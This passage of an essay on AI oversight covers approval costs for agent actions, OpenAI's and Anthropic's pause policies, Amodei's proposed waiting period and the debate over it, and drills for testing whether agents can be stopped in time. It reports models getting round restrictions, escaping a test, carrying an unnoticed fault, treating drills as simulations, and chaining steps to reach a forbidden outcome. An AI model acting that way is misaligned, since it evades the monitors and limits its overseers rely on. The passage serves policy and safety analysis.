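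| Order €3,000 of stock | Yes until the supplier ships it, then only by returning it | Delayed commitment and a spending limit |
| Pay a €3,000 invoice | Only if the recipient or a bank helps | Approval, after a delay |
| Email a customer list to an outside address | No | Approval, or no access at all |

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 of these actions a day, of which 30 are payments and ten are emails containing customer data to people outside the organisation. If each approval takes three minutes, approving only those 40 takes two hours a day, while approving all 1,000 would take 50 hours. Staff are also more likely to read 40 requests properly than 1,000.

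The right category may depend on circumstances that you can't tell from the tool's name. An email to a colleague is far easier to contain than the same email to a stranger. An edit to a price list is easy to undo until the website publishes the new prices at midnight.

More capable agents make this harder because they combine actions. An agent might edit the draft, attach it to a meeting invitation and add an outside guest. Each step is in one of the first two rows of the table, but together they have the same effect as an action in the last row. The software therefore has to classify an action by where the information ends up, or a monitor has to follow the whole sequence, as OpenAI's now does.

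### AI companies as users of their own models

The companies that build the most capable models usually use them first, in their own research. Such a company is both the vendor and the deployer, so no contract prevents it from stopping. But a pause slows its research while competitors continue theirs.

OpenAI has nonetheless paused internal use more than once. It suspended access to the long-running model after the model got round its restrictions, and used the failures to build new tests and a better monitor. When staff replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

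After other OpenAI models escaped from a test, in an incident involving the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, the company halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. Amazon, by comparison, kept its coding agent running after a 13-hour interruption.

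The companies' standing policies are less definite than these examples. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, the rigorous arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

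Anthropic's original policy contained a clearer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the automatic pause. Anthropic calls the latest version, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, and includes an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

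| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Standing policy | Voluntary framework, without the earlier automatic pause | Safeguards during development at the "Critical" level |
| Immediate trigger | Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen | Pause if staff can't clear a top-priority alert in 30 minutes |
| Recent pauses and delays | Six-week delay in starting to train its next model, and later releases | Internal access to one model, tool-using research runs, two weeks of reinforcement learning |
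| New limit on internal use | 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | Stricter isolation for its most capable models |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators working inside the company, and METR's investigation | Plans to involve outside organisations |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the most useful item here, because an outsider with access to the records could check whether staff followed it. Anthropic is ahead on outside access. Management at both companies decides whether to stop, and some staff think it is not stopping enough. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at both companies believe the most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones.

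### A waiting period before the next model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Under the proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend it. The government could also block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

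This is a restriction by task, like taking payments away from the retailer's agent and leaving it to answer questions. It aims to prevent an unusual kind of damage that is hard to undo. If a model with a hidden fault helps build its successor, the fault may affect the successor's code or training data, and researchers would have to recheck all of it. If they find the fault 40 days after training ends, a 14-day wait leaves them 26 days of work to recheck, and a 60-day wait leaves none. Anthropic's January incident took about seven months to find, so even a 90-day wait could be too short unless researchers search much harder during it.

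Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version on its own as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate and compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, models the effect and estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimated delay is about two weeks for the 14-day wait and only two or three days for the six-week training delay. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The delays are small partly because a company can keep improving its models with the previous generation during each wait. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and favours pausing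 AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. He argues that large laboratories can spread the fixed costs of compliance over a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

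Sacks's objection to the mandatory assessments and testing in Amodei's plan is reasonable if the law defines its targets loosely. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to models well ahead of earlier ones, not to a retailer's custom refund model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A law that exempts small models avoids the problem Sacks raises but does not address the danger from those models.

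Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both since shown. But Anthropic chose to wait only 14 days by itself, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days it thinks the law should require of every company. That is roughly what one would expect when only one company bears the disadvantages of stopping, and it supports Amodei's view that only a law would bind every company.

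### Tests of whether stopping keeps pace

An organisation could test whether it can still stop its agents in time by running the same drill with every new model. Staff would give the agent a realistic task in a closed copy of their systems, with a decoy server standing in for an outside company. They would record when the agent first contacted the decoy and when the stop took effect. A stop that takes effect after that contact is too late, however quickly it worked.

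If 30 drills produced no late stops, the true rate would probably be below about 10%. If the old model produced three late stops in 30 drills and the new one produces 12, withdrawal works less well on the new model, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The people watching the monitors shouldn't know when a drill is under way. The agent may still treat the drill as a simulation, as Claude models did in Anthropic's tests, so the results need checking against near-misses in real work.

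Monitors need to be tested on incidents that their designers have never seen. OpenAI's replays showed that its new safeguards could catch failures like those it had built them to catch. In a harder test, OpenAI would run its monitors on Anthropic's four incidents, and Anthropic would run its monitors on OpenAI's. Neither company would have to publish its records, since METR or a government institute could hold them and report only how many incidents each monitor caught and how long it took.

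A restore drill would test whether staff can undo an agent's changes after withdrawing it. Staff would let an agent work for a day on a copy of the office systems, revoke its access, and try to restore the copy to its state before the agent started. They would count what they restored exactly, what they could only compensate for, and what had already left the organisation. If the last group grows with each new model while the number of approvals stays the same, the organisation is giving its agents irreversible powers faster than it is adding checks.

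Companies should also publish how long each incident went unnoticed. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. If such delays shorten to hours over the next few generations of models, monitoring is keeping up with capability. If they still last months while agents get faster, quicker kill switches will make little difference.
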